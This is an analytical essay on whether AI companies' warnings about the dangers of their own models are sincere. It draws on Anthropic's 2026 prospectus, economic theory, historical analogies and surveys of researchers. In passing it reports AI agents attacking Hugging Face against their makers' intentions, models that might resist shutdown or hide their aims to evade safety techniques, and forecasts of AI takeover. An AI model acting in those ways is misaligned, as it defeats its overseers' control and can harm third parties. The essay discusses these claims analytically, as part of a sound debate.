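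| Mythos is unusually capable at hacking (April 2026) | Measured capability | AI Security Institute's simulated attack, without defenders | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5 equalled this in May |
| AI agents may act against their makers' intentions | Incident | Hugging Face's disclosure; METR and Redwood investigators | Confirmed, with little damage and safeguards reduced |
| AI could help novices make biological weapons | Forecast, partly tested | Randomised trial of 153 novices with mid-2025 models | No significant difference; 2026 models untested |
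| AI is speeding up AI research | Company's own measurement | None of the 26% index; outside trends are mixed | Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace |
| A swarm could be able to take over the internet (September 2026) | Forecast for March–September 2027 | None yet; security experts disagree | Open |
| AI could cause human extinction | Forecast | None | Untested |

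## Who gains from warning about one's own product

Outsiders cannot yet test whether AI agents could seize the internet or whether AI could kill everyone, so many people judge these warnings by what the speaker stands to gain. A warning is stronger evidence if it hurts the company that gives it than if it helps. Critics suggest that fear can help an AI company by advertising its product's power, bringing in rules that shut out competitors, drawing attention away from present harms, or attracting staff.

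### Experts who sell the cure

People who sell protection gain from fear because frightened customers buy more. Their customers also have trouble telling afterwards whether they needed the protection. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term credence goods for products whose value the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. A driver whose garage has replaced his brake pads does not know whether the old ones would have lasted another year, because the car stops either way. The mechanic who inspected the pads also sold the new ones, so he earned more by finding the old ones worn.

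Some experts give in to this temptation. In a field experiment published in 2020, the economists Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient with slight tooth decay that needed no filling to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter proposed treating it anyway. A patient can get a second opinion from a dentist who will not do the work, but taxpayers rarely had such an opinion on the bombers they paid for.

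A company warning about its own product is more like a mechanic who calls to say that the brake pads he fitted last week may fail. The driver believes him because the call will cost the garage money. AI companies' warnings would deserve the same trust if they cost the companies as much, but the danger they describe extends beyond their customers. Faulty brake pads mainly endanger the driver who bought them, and cigarettes mainly kill smokers, while an AI system that escaped human control could kill people who had never used it. A firm that cancels its Claude subscription is no safer from extinction, and it may lose business to a competitor that keeps one. The warning therefore gives each customer almost no reason to stay away, so most of the company's losses from it would have to come through action by voters, legislators and courts.

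### What a warning can cost

Airlines learned to avoid mentioning danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s carriers kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it responded to threats of hijacking and bombing by advertising its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn believes the bombing persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

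Gioino argues that Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of care, but make the public think all AI is dangerous. She cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that chief executives' warnings made AI unpopular and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The poll does not show why people distrust AI, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

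The distrust has had political consequences, whatever caused it. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026), an NPR report, describes data centres as a heated issue in the November midterm elections. Technology shares fell after the vote because investors expected the new Congress to crack down. (Anthropic is one of NPR's financial supporters.) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company's years of public warnings will make it hard to argue in court that it did not know of the danger.

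Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks no company would want its warnings to lead to pauses and slowdowns, because these threaten growth. If the warnings are marketing, he says, they are "a massive failure". He thought they could hurt both Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. But Anthropic's sale in November was the largest on record. OpenAI did postpone its sale, but it did so after an incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, rather than after a warning.

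Kantrowitz also treats the industry as if its companies all gained and lost together. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous, the distrust spreads to every developer, while the reputation for caution goes mostly to Anthropic. The company courts business customers by stressing safety, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. A warning could therefore hurt the industry and still help the company that gives it.

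### Danger as proof of power

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's inflated claims about its own power. He was writing about critics, such as those who believed social media companies' claims about how well they could manipulate people. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, applies a similar idea to warnings from inside the companies. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that firms hoping to be worth a trillion dollars must seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Warning that a machine could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and customers may assume it can also handle routine office work. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real, but he thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and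 advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it.

*The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), by the journalist Om Malik, objects to the name of Anthropic's Mythos model. To the ancient Greeks, he writes, a mythos was a story that people received without verifying it, and he thinks Anthropic wants people to treat its claims that way. But outsiders verified a good deal of what Anthropic said about Mythos, and Anthropic paid for or took part in some of that checking.

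Some experimental evidence supports the idea that warnings attract people. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments in which people read descriptions of television programmes and films and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Some descriptions of violent programmes carried a warning label, and some of these labels cited the US Surgeon General. The warnings tended to make the programmes more appealing, especially when they cited an authority and among readers who tend to resent being told what to do. Labels that described the violence without advising against it had less effect. Bushman and Stack called the idea that warnings attract viewers the forbidden fruit theory.

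The result carries over to AI only in part. Violence is part of what people enjoy in a violent film, so the label also helped them find it. They were rating their interest in an evening's entertainment at no cost, whereas a company choosing software pays for it and can test it first. The most effective labels quoted a public authority, whereas an AI company is talking about itself. Warnings about other products have worked as intended. In 2016 Noel Brewer and colleagues reported a trial in which they put pictures of the damage done by smoking on the cigarette packs of about half of some 2,000 American smokers for four weeks. Of that group, 40 per cent tried to quit, against 34 per cent of those whose packs carried only the usual text.

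The appeal of forbidden fruit may help explain why people read about dangerous AI and why some try a chatbot out of curiosity, but it explains Anthropic's sales poorly. Moran puts those sales at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Amodei was already giving grave warnings in 2025, when sales were much lower. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, published by The Paypers, attributes the growth to demand for the company's models, particularly for its programming tool, Claude Code. Programmers find out within days whether such a tool works.

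### Newport's dilemma

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' publicity about the dangers of their own products. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

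The comparison leaves out that Ford could prevent the fires by recalling its own trucks, whereas if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on. Anthropic's staff could therefore believe in the danger and still think they do more good by competing. Newport is right to distrust this reasoning, because acting on it makes the company rich. A commenter on his post pointed out that fossil fuel companies also understood the harm their product did and carried on, though they hid what they knew.

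What people do is better evidence of what they believe than either man's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Nobody has established what the right share is, and much safety research needs people more than computers. Still, that is a small share for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent.

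### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain, for instance by keeping smaller competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Sacks also had a stake in the dispute, since the administration wanted to stop the states from regulating AI.

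The charge relies on a sound piece of economics. Many of the costs of obeying a rule do not depend on a company's size. Suppose that a safety licence costs $20 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, and a start-up might have $50 million:

*Anthropic: $20 million ÷ $35 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent of revenue*

*Start-up: $20 million ÷ $50 million = 40 per cent of revenue*

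A licensing requirement would hardly affect Anthropic, but it might force a start-up to close. The companies that warned of catastrophe would then have fewer competitors, whether or not they had planned it.

Amodei replied that Anthropic sells its models to start-ups and would lose by harming them. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers Sacks on small firms, but it does not rule out an advantage over middle-sized rivals, or over companies that give their models away and cannot control what users do with them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, which is also evidence against a common plot.

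Alexander calls capture the most popular of the cynical theories and says that all of them are "clearly false". He mainly offers evidence that the warnings are sincere, such as the worries of academics with no company to protect. But a sincere person can still benefit from a rule, so this evidence does not settle who would gain.

Anthropic's accounts give a better reason for doubt, at least about the slowdown Amodei proposed in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reproduces Wall Street Journal figures showing that the company owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of the contracts. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than the company's revenue in the year to September. Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing quickly, and a long pause in developing new models would make that harder.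 A slowdown would be expensive but would not ruin the company, because it has a lot of cash and could keep selling its existing models.

A slowdown that bound everyone could still suit a company that was ahead. Zvi, who has followed Anthropic's policies closely, reads its prospectus as a promise to use outside evaluators unconditionally, but to slow down only if the whole industry agrees. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe. If the company delays a model while its rivals press ahead, that would be evidence against the capture theory.

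### Distraction and recruitment

Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms, and he cites an earlier example of the tactic. In 2013, he writes, Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a capsule transport system that existed only on paper, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. He also notes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, including Musk, paused their own work. This is fair evidence that they gave up nothing by signing. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted, because a company may refuse to stop alone and still prefer that everyone stop.

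Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction theory in experiments published in 2025. They showed people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The theory therefore looks weak as an account of public opinion. But Kayser-Bril's argument is about legislators, who have limited time for hearings and drafting, and a survey of the public cannot show how legislators spent that time.

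Recruitment is the least discussed way to gain from a warning, and in Anthropic's case one of the best supported. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that Jacob Coxon joined the company earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The same article argues that for five years talk of existential risk did Anthropic very little harm and set it apart from OpenAI. People who join because of that reputation are also the most likely to leave publicly if they lose faith, as Coxon did in September.

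Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by resigning, according to Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Both warned against their own financial interest. Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that former employees can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups by speaking out, but adds that this does not invalidate what they say. Few book deals pay as much as shares in a leading AI company, so both still seem to have made a financial sacrifice.

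### Selling the bomb shelter

Some AI developers now combine the two kinds of warning. They announce that their model can break into computers, and offer it to selected organisations so that they can find and repair their weak points first. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 organisations, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power and water, according to Askayo's blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

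Altman compared this to building a bomb and then selling "a bomb shelter for $100 million" to customers the builder chooses. In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he concedes that some safety concerns are real, but says that fear is probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few. He was talking about his main competitor, and OpenAI soon adopted a similar arrangement. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access under looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

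The comparison with a company that sells shelters against its own bomb leaves out the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic expected that within 6 to 12 months many other developers might have models as capable as Mythos, and might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos in the British government's hacking test within a month. An organisation that repaired its software with Mythos was therefore also protecting itself against criminals who would use other companies' models. This makes Anthropic partly a seller of protection, which gives it a reason to describe the threat as large and close.

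Customers can check more of this than a driver can check about his brake pads. If Mythos finds a flaw, a programmer can try to reproduce it, and outside firms did so for many of Anthropic's findings. A customer cannot easily tell whether it needed Mythos, but it could find out by running a cheaper model on the same code and counting the serious flaws that only Mythos found. Anthropic would have an interest in the answer even if access were free, because an organisation that has built its security checks around one company's model is likely to become a paying customer.

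Altman's comparison leaves out a drawback of restricting access. A company that invites 11 organisations, or 160, decides who can repair their software early, and smaller firms outside the group depend on its judgement. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped those firms, but it would also have helped attackers. Letting defenders go first was a defensible choice for Anthropic in April, even if it was also good business.

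### Ninety-three pages of risk

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document American law requires from a company selling shares to the public for the first time. None of the companies that warn of extinction had previously had to describe the danger to investors who could sue if the description was misleading. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus has 335 pages, so risks take up 28 per cent of it. An earlier draft had about 80 pages on risk out of 261, nearly twice as many as on the company's business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and sold shares in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risk, or 14 per cent.

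Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus acknowledges this concern even "within our organization". Anthropic also told investors that its models might resist being shut down, and that some had become better at getting round safety techniques by concealing their aims. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace safety.

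Securities law gives every company a reason to write such a list. A prospectus must set out the material risks of the investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a significant falsehood or omission in the filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the offer price, which for this sale came to $81.3 billion. Judges have also dismissed lawsuits over failed forecasts when the prospectus contained specific warnings. Careful lawyers therefore include even unlikely risks, since an extra warning only adds a page and an omission might cost the company billions. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

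The columnist Michael Hiltzik reaches a similar view in the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), calling the prospectus "a fair example of the genre". But the law doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote more than twice as many pages as SpaceX, which faced the same rules. Anthropic may have had to write more because of its earlier warnings. Its chief executive had spent years talking about catastrophe, so leaving the subject out would have looked like hiding a material fact.

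Zvi read Anthropic's 335-page filing closely and found little sign that the company was using danger to advertise itself. Existential risk appears only briefly, in the passive voice, and the filing mostly treats the difficulty of controlling Anthropic's models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Zvi takes the risk of extinction very seriously, so he may notice restraint where another reader would see alarm. Still, the filing was addressed to investors, who should respond best to frightening claims according to Serazio's theory, and Anthropic seems to have toned those claims down. Liability may also explain some of this, because a company can be sued for overstating what its product can do.

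### What the share price can show

Anthropic had told investors to expect a price of $70 to $78 a share, but on 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83. The shares began trading the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. Someone who believes that fear sells could take this as proof.

The price cannot show that, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had never issued a warning. Investors were buying a company whose first-half revenue had risen from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. They had also known Amodei's views on catastrophe for years, so the price already reflected most of what was in the prospectus on that subject.

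Events in the weeks before the sale support the opposite conclusion just as well. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month. The valuations under discussion fell to $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The valuation therefore fell in the same period that the prospectus put the risk of extinction in front of every investor. The briefing and the market explain that fall well enough without the warning, and there is equal reason for caution in crediting the warning with the rise on 19 November.

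The first-day rise also measures something else. Banks usually set the price of a new share below what the market will pay, and Ritter's records of American offerings since 1980 show an average first-day gain of a little under 20 per cent. Anthropic's 17 per cent was ordinary. Buyers had ordered about six times as many shares as there were, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). About half of the institutions that applied received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), and some of them presumably bought on the open market instead. The gain went to the people who had been allotted shares:

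*($97.17 − $83) × 980 million ≈ $13.9 billion*

If Anthropic had been able to sell at the closing price, it and its founders would have collected that money themselves. American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fall makes the demand for Anthropic's shares more impressive but doesn't explain it. Shares in SpaceX, which had a much shorter list of risks, rose from $135 to more than $200 after its share sale and later fell to about $108.

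A better test became possible on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares first had a public price. Economists can now compare the shares with the rest of the market in the hours after Amodei or one of his researchers issues a warning. If the shares usually rise relative to the market, that will be the first direct evidence that fear sells, but if they usually fall, the warnings will look more like admissions against the company's interest. The comparison will need many warnings, and it should leave out those issued the day Anthropic announces a new model, because investors would be reacting to both at once.

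## Which past cases the AI warnings resemble

If economists find that Anthropic's shares rise when Amodei gives a warning, they will know that warnings benefit the company financially, but not whether the warnings are true. Many people try to judge whether they are true by comparing AI companies with the Air Force of the 1950s or with cigarette makers. The table splits the AI warnings into three kinds, because outsiders can test a claim about a current model far more easily than a forecast of extinction.

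| Case | Whose product was the danger | What the speaker sold or sought | Could outsiders check? | Did people without a stake agree? | Did the claim have a date? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | Soviet Union's | Bombers | No, the evidence was secret | Few had any evidence | Yes, 1959–60 | Forecast several times too high |
| Missile gap | Soviet Union's | Missiles | Not until the satellites | American outsiders often did; British analysts were lower | Yes, 1960–63 | Four launchers in mid-1961 |
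| Year 2000 | The computer industry's own | Repairs | Yes, by changing a clock | On the fault, yes; on the collapse, less and less | Yes, to the minute | Fault real, no collapse |
| Terrorist cells | Al-Qaeda's | Budgets and powers | No, the FBI held the evidence | At first; later many did not | Sometimes | Almost no cells found |
| Computer-security figures | Criminals' | Security software | Seldom, the data were private | Not on the famous figures | Sometimes | Crime real, figures unsound |
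| Tobacco, lead, asbestos | The maker's own | The product, by denying harm | Slowly, since makers paid for much of the research | They increasingly disagreed with the makers | No | Harm real, denial false |
| AI: what current models can do | The speaker's own | AI models | Partly | Testers confirmed much of it | Present tense | Mostly confirmed, some figures unproven |
| AI: how soon worse will come | The speaker's and rivals' | AI models | Not before the date | Divided | Sometimes | Open |
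| AI: extinction | The speaker's and rivals' | AI models | No | Many think it possible | Rarely | Unknown |

Everyone in the table stood to gain from being believed, so a motive to exaggerate cannot by itself separate the false claims from the accurate ones. The opinion of people without a stake is a better guide. The doctors who linked smoking to cancer had no stake and were right, as were the academics who objected to McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate. The missile gap is an exception, because the outside experts on the Gaither committee wrongly believed in the danger, though they added no evidence to the government's own. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI researchers outside the companies have their own evidence, as the doctors did, or rely on the companies' evidence, as the committee relied on the government's.

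### How the lists were chosen

All five inflation cases in the table are there because people remember them as exaggerations, so they can't show how often people who profit from a warning exaggerate.

The denial list has the same fault. Tobacco, lead and asbestos are notorious because they killed people after their suppliers had called them safe, and hardly anyone writes the history of a reassurance that was correct. In 2008 opponents sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, had an obvious interest in calling it safe, but the collider has run for years without harming the planet.

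A fair estimate of how often people who gain from fear overstate a danger would have to count all their warnings, including those that proved true. Hurricane researchers at Louisiana State University, whose work depended on grants, warned for years that a strong storm could flood New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people.

DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerant gases called CFCs, spent years disputing evidence that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1986 it began to support international limits on CFCs, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. It was also developing substitutes that customers would have to buy once governments restricted the old gases. DuPont could therefore profit from warning about its own product, and the danger was real.

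Other warnings were partly right. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and hinted that Germany was already interested. Szilard had patented the nuclear chain reaction and wanted money for experiments, and the government soon provided $6,000. He was right about the bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Thomas Edison, who sold direct-current electricity, campaigned in the late 1880s against the alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse. High-voltage wires did kill workmen in New York, but alternating current proved safe enough for homes almost everywhere.

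People have also warned about their own work when they had little to gain. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA objected, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing seven astronauts. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend some gene-splicing experiments. Within a few years, further research persuaded most of them that the risks were smaller than they had feared, and governments relaxed the rules.

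Like the five inflation cases, these six are not a representative sample. They are easy to find because a disaster followed or famous people took part. When a carmaker recalls a model with weak brakes and garages repair it, nobody writes a book about the warning. False alarms that nobody believed are also forgotten. Nobody has compiled a full list of such warnings, and a tally would also depend on how the counter scored people like Edison, who was right about the danger of the wires but wrong about the danger in homes.

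The Zurich case is rare because the total number of dentists is known, and about 28 per cent of them recommended treatment the patient did not need.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Suppose that someone starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's product is catastrophically dangerous, and that a company with such a product would warn the public 90 per cent of the time. The effect of a warning then depends on the false-warning rate, meaning how often a company would warn even if there were no such danger. If companies would do so 60 per cent of the time, because fear helps them, Bayes' rule gives this result (all the numbers are invented):

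*(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14*

If warnings are so costly that only 10 per cent of harmless companies would issue one, the same warning has a much larger effect:

*(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50*

Whether AI companies resemble the Air Force or the tobacco companies depends on the false-warning rate, meaning how likely a company is to issue the warning when the danger isn't real. The rate is high if companies gain from fear, as the Air Force did, and low if they are reluctant to admit harm, as the tobacco companies were. At a rate of 90 per cent the warning would carry no information, because a company would be equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real.

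The starting estimate matters just as much. The middle column below uses the Zurich rate. That rate may not carry over to AI companies, because dentists can lose their licences and were recommending a filling, not warning of a catastrophe.

| Chance of danger before the warning | If 60% of harmless companies would warn | If 28% would | If 10% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% |
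| 30% | 39% | 58% | 79% |

Ten warnings that share one motive are little stronger evidence than a single warning. If ten AI companies each had a false-warning rate of 60 per cent and decided independently whether to warn, their warnings would raise a 10 per cent estimate that the danger is real to 86 per cent. But their decisions are not independent, because the companies hire from the same small group of researchers, compete for the same investors and read one another's statements.

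The calculation also leaves out the companies that did not warn. Meta and Nvidia have mostly played down the danger, but including them should lower the estimate only a little, because they would probably be reassuring even if the danger were real.

### Like the Air Force, and unlike it

The Air Force and the AI companies both controlled the evidence. In 1960 the Air Force kept its list of suspected missile sites from the CIA, and in 2026 only an AI company can examine a model it has not released. Both also needed very large sums from people who could not check their claims. AI developers justify continuing their work by what a less careful competitor might build, much as the Air Force justified more bombers by what Moscow might build.

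The Air Force, however, never told Congress that its own bombers were the danger, and it asked for more of them. Amodei has asked for outside inspectors and a slower pace across his industry, which would restrict his own company too. People who call themselves dangerous can still be lying, as Khrushchev was when he claimed to have missiles he did not have. But Khrushchev wanted his enemies to fear him and leave him alone, and he did not invite them to inspect his factories.

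The agreed intelligence estimates of the 1950s were more cautious than what Air Force generals told the Senate. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, claimed that executives and senior researchers at AI companies express fear in private but soften their wording for the press. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. If he is right, the public warnings understate what these people believe. This is one man's account, although several of his former colleagues have supported parts of it.

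Interviews with laboratory staff have a similar limit. Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published 12 of the interviews. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

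### Researchers outside the companies

The largest collection of opinions from people with no obvious stake comes from AI Impacts, a small American research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

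The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier, but this may overstate the rise in concern. The mean was already 16.2 per cent then, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The executives' campaign did not create the concern, since researchers gave a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, seven years before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

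Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing than others. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection for the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the group paid respondents, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent. These checks are reassuring about 2023, when 15 per cent replied, but the later survey had a lower response rate. None of the checks shows what people who never opened the invitation thought.

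Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much this could matter. In the 2024 survey 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Suppose that researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as the others (an invented ratio). Their share of everyone invited would then be:

*0.51 ÷ (2 − 0.51) ≈ 0.34*

A third of the field would still be a large minority. For the true share to be only 5 per cent, worried researchers would have to have been about 20 times as likely to reply as other researchers. That much bias is hard to believe in a survey whose invitation did not mention risk.

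A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of a Harvard University audience that had come to hear about the subject, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. The AI Impacts survey is much better in this respect. Selection can also work the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

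The wording of the question is a more serious problem. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers a world in which everyone is alive but machines or a few people hold all the power. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates, so headlines about a 10 per cent chance of extinction go beyond the data. She also cites an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million, which would turn 10 per cent into roughly one in ten million. Grace replies that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that people who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is a fair answer, but if a change of format can have such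 an effect on anyone, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Other survey answers suggest that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, which had a response rate of only 4 per cent, 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

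AI Impacts is not neutral either, since it has ties to the community that worries about AI catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that its 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. But 34 per cent of respondents in 2024 wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years and the same share wanted it to develop slower, which would be surprising in a sample of campaigners.

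The 2023 AI Impacts survey supports Alexander's argument that concern is not confined to the companies, since respondents from industry and from universities both had medians of at least 5 per cent. But it does not make the outsiders independent witnesses like the cancer researchers, who had studied patients. On extinction, the outsiders are closer to the Gaither committee, which was well informed but had no decisive evidence of its own.

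### Different comparisons for different claims

The choice of reference class matters least for claims about what a current model can do, because an outside test can outweigh it. Suppose a good test confirms a true claim 90 per cent of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5 per cent of the time (these numbers are also invented). If the test confirmed the claim, the sceptic who reached 14 per cent after the company's warning would move to 75 per cent, and the person who had reached 50 per cent would move to 95, so both would now act on the claim.

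The AI warnings most closely resemble those of security vendors, which were reliable when others could reproduce the findings. Anthropic's count of software flaws passed much of this test, but its percentage for the spying campaign did not.

Claims about when AI will reach some ability resemble the missile gap more closely than any other case on the list. Both predict what an opponent or a machine could do by some date, and both rest on assumptions about how fast it will improve. Official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers for 1961 fell as the date approached, because analysts kept finding that they had expected too much. AI researchers have instead kept finding that they had expected too little, and their forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts asks them when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061 in 2016,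 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the 2024 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

But these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. The change of wording moved the date by 56 years, almost three times as far as eight years of progress had.

People with less to gain also tend to expect slower change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the companies. Another expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expects considerably less progress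 than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio. The company researchers may be better informed, since they see new models first, or they may be influenced by their employers' expectations. A listener should therefore discount a company's predicted date more heavily than its account of the danger.

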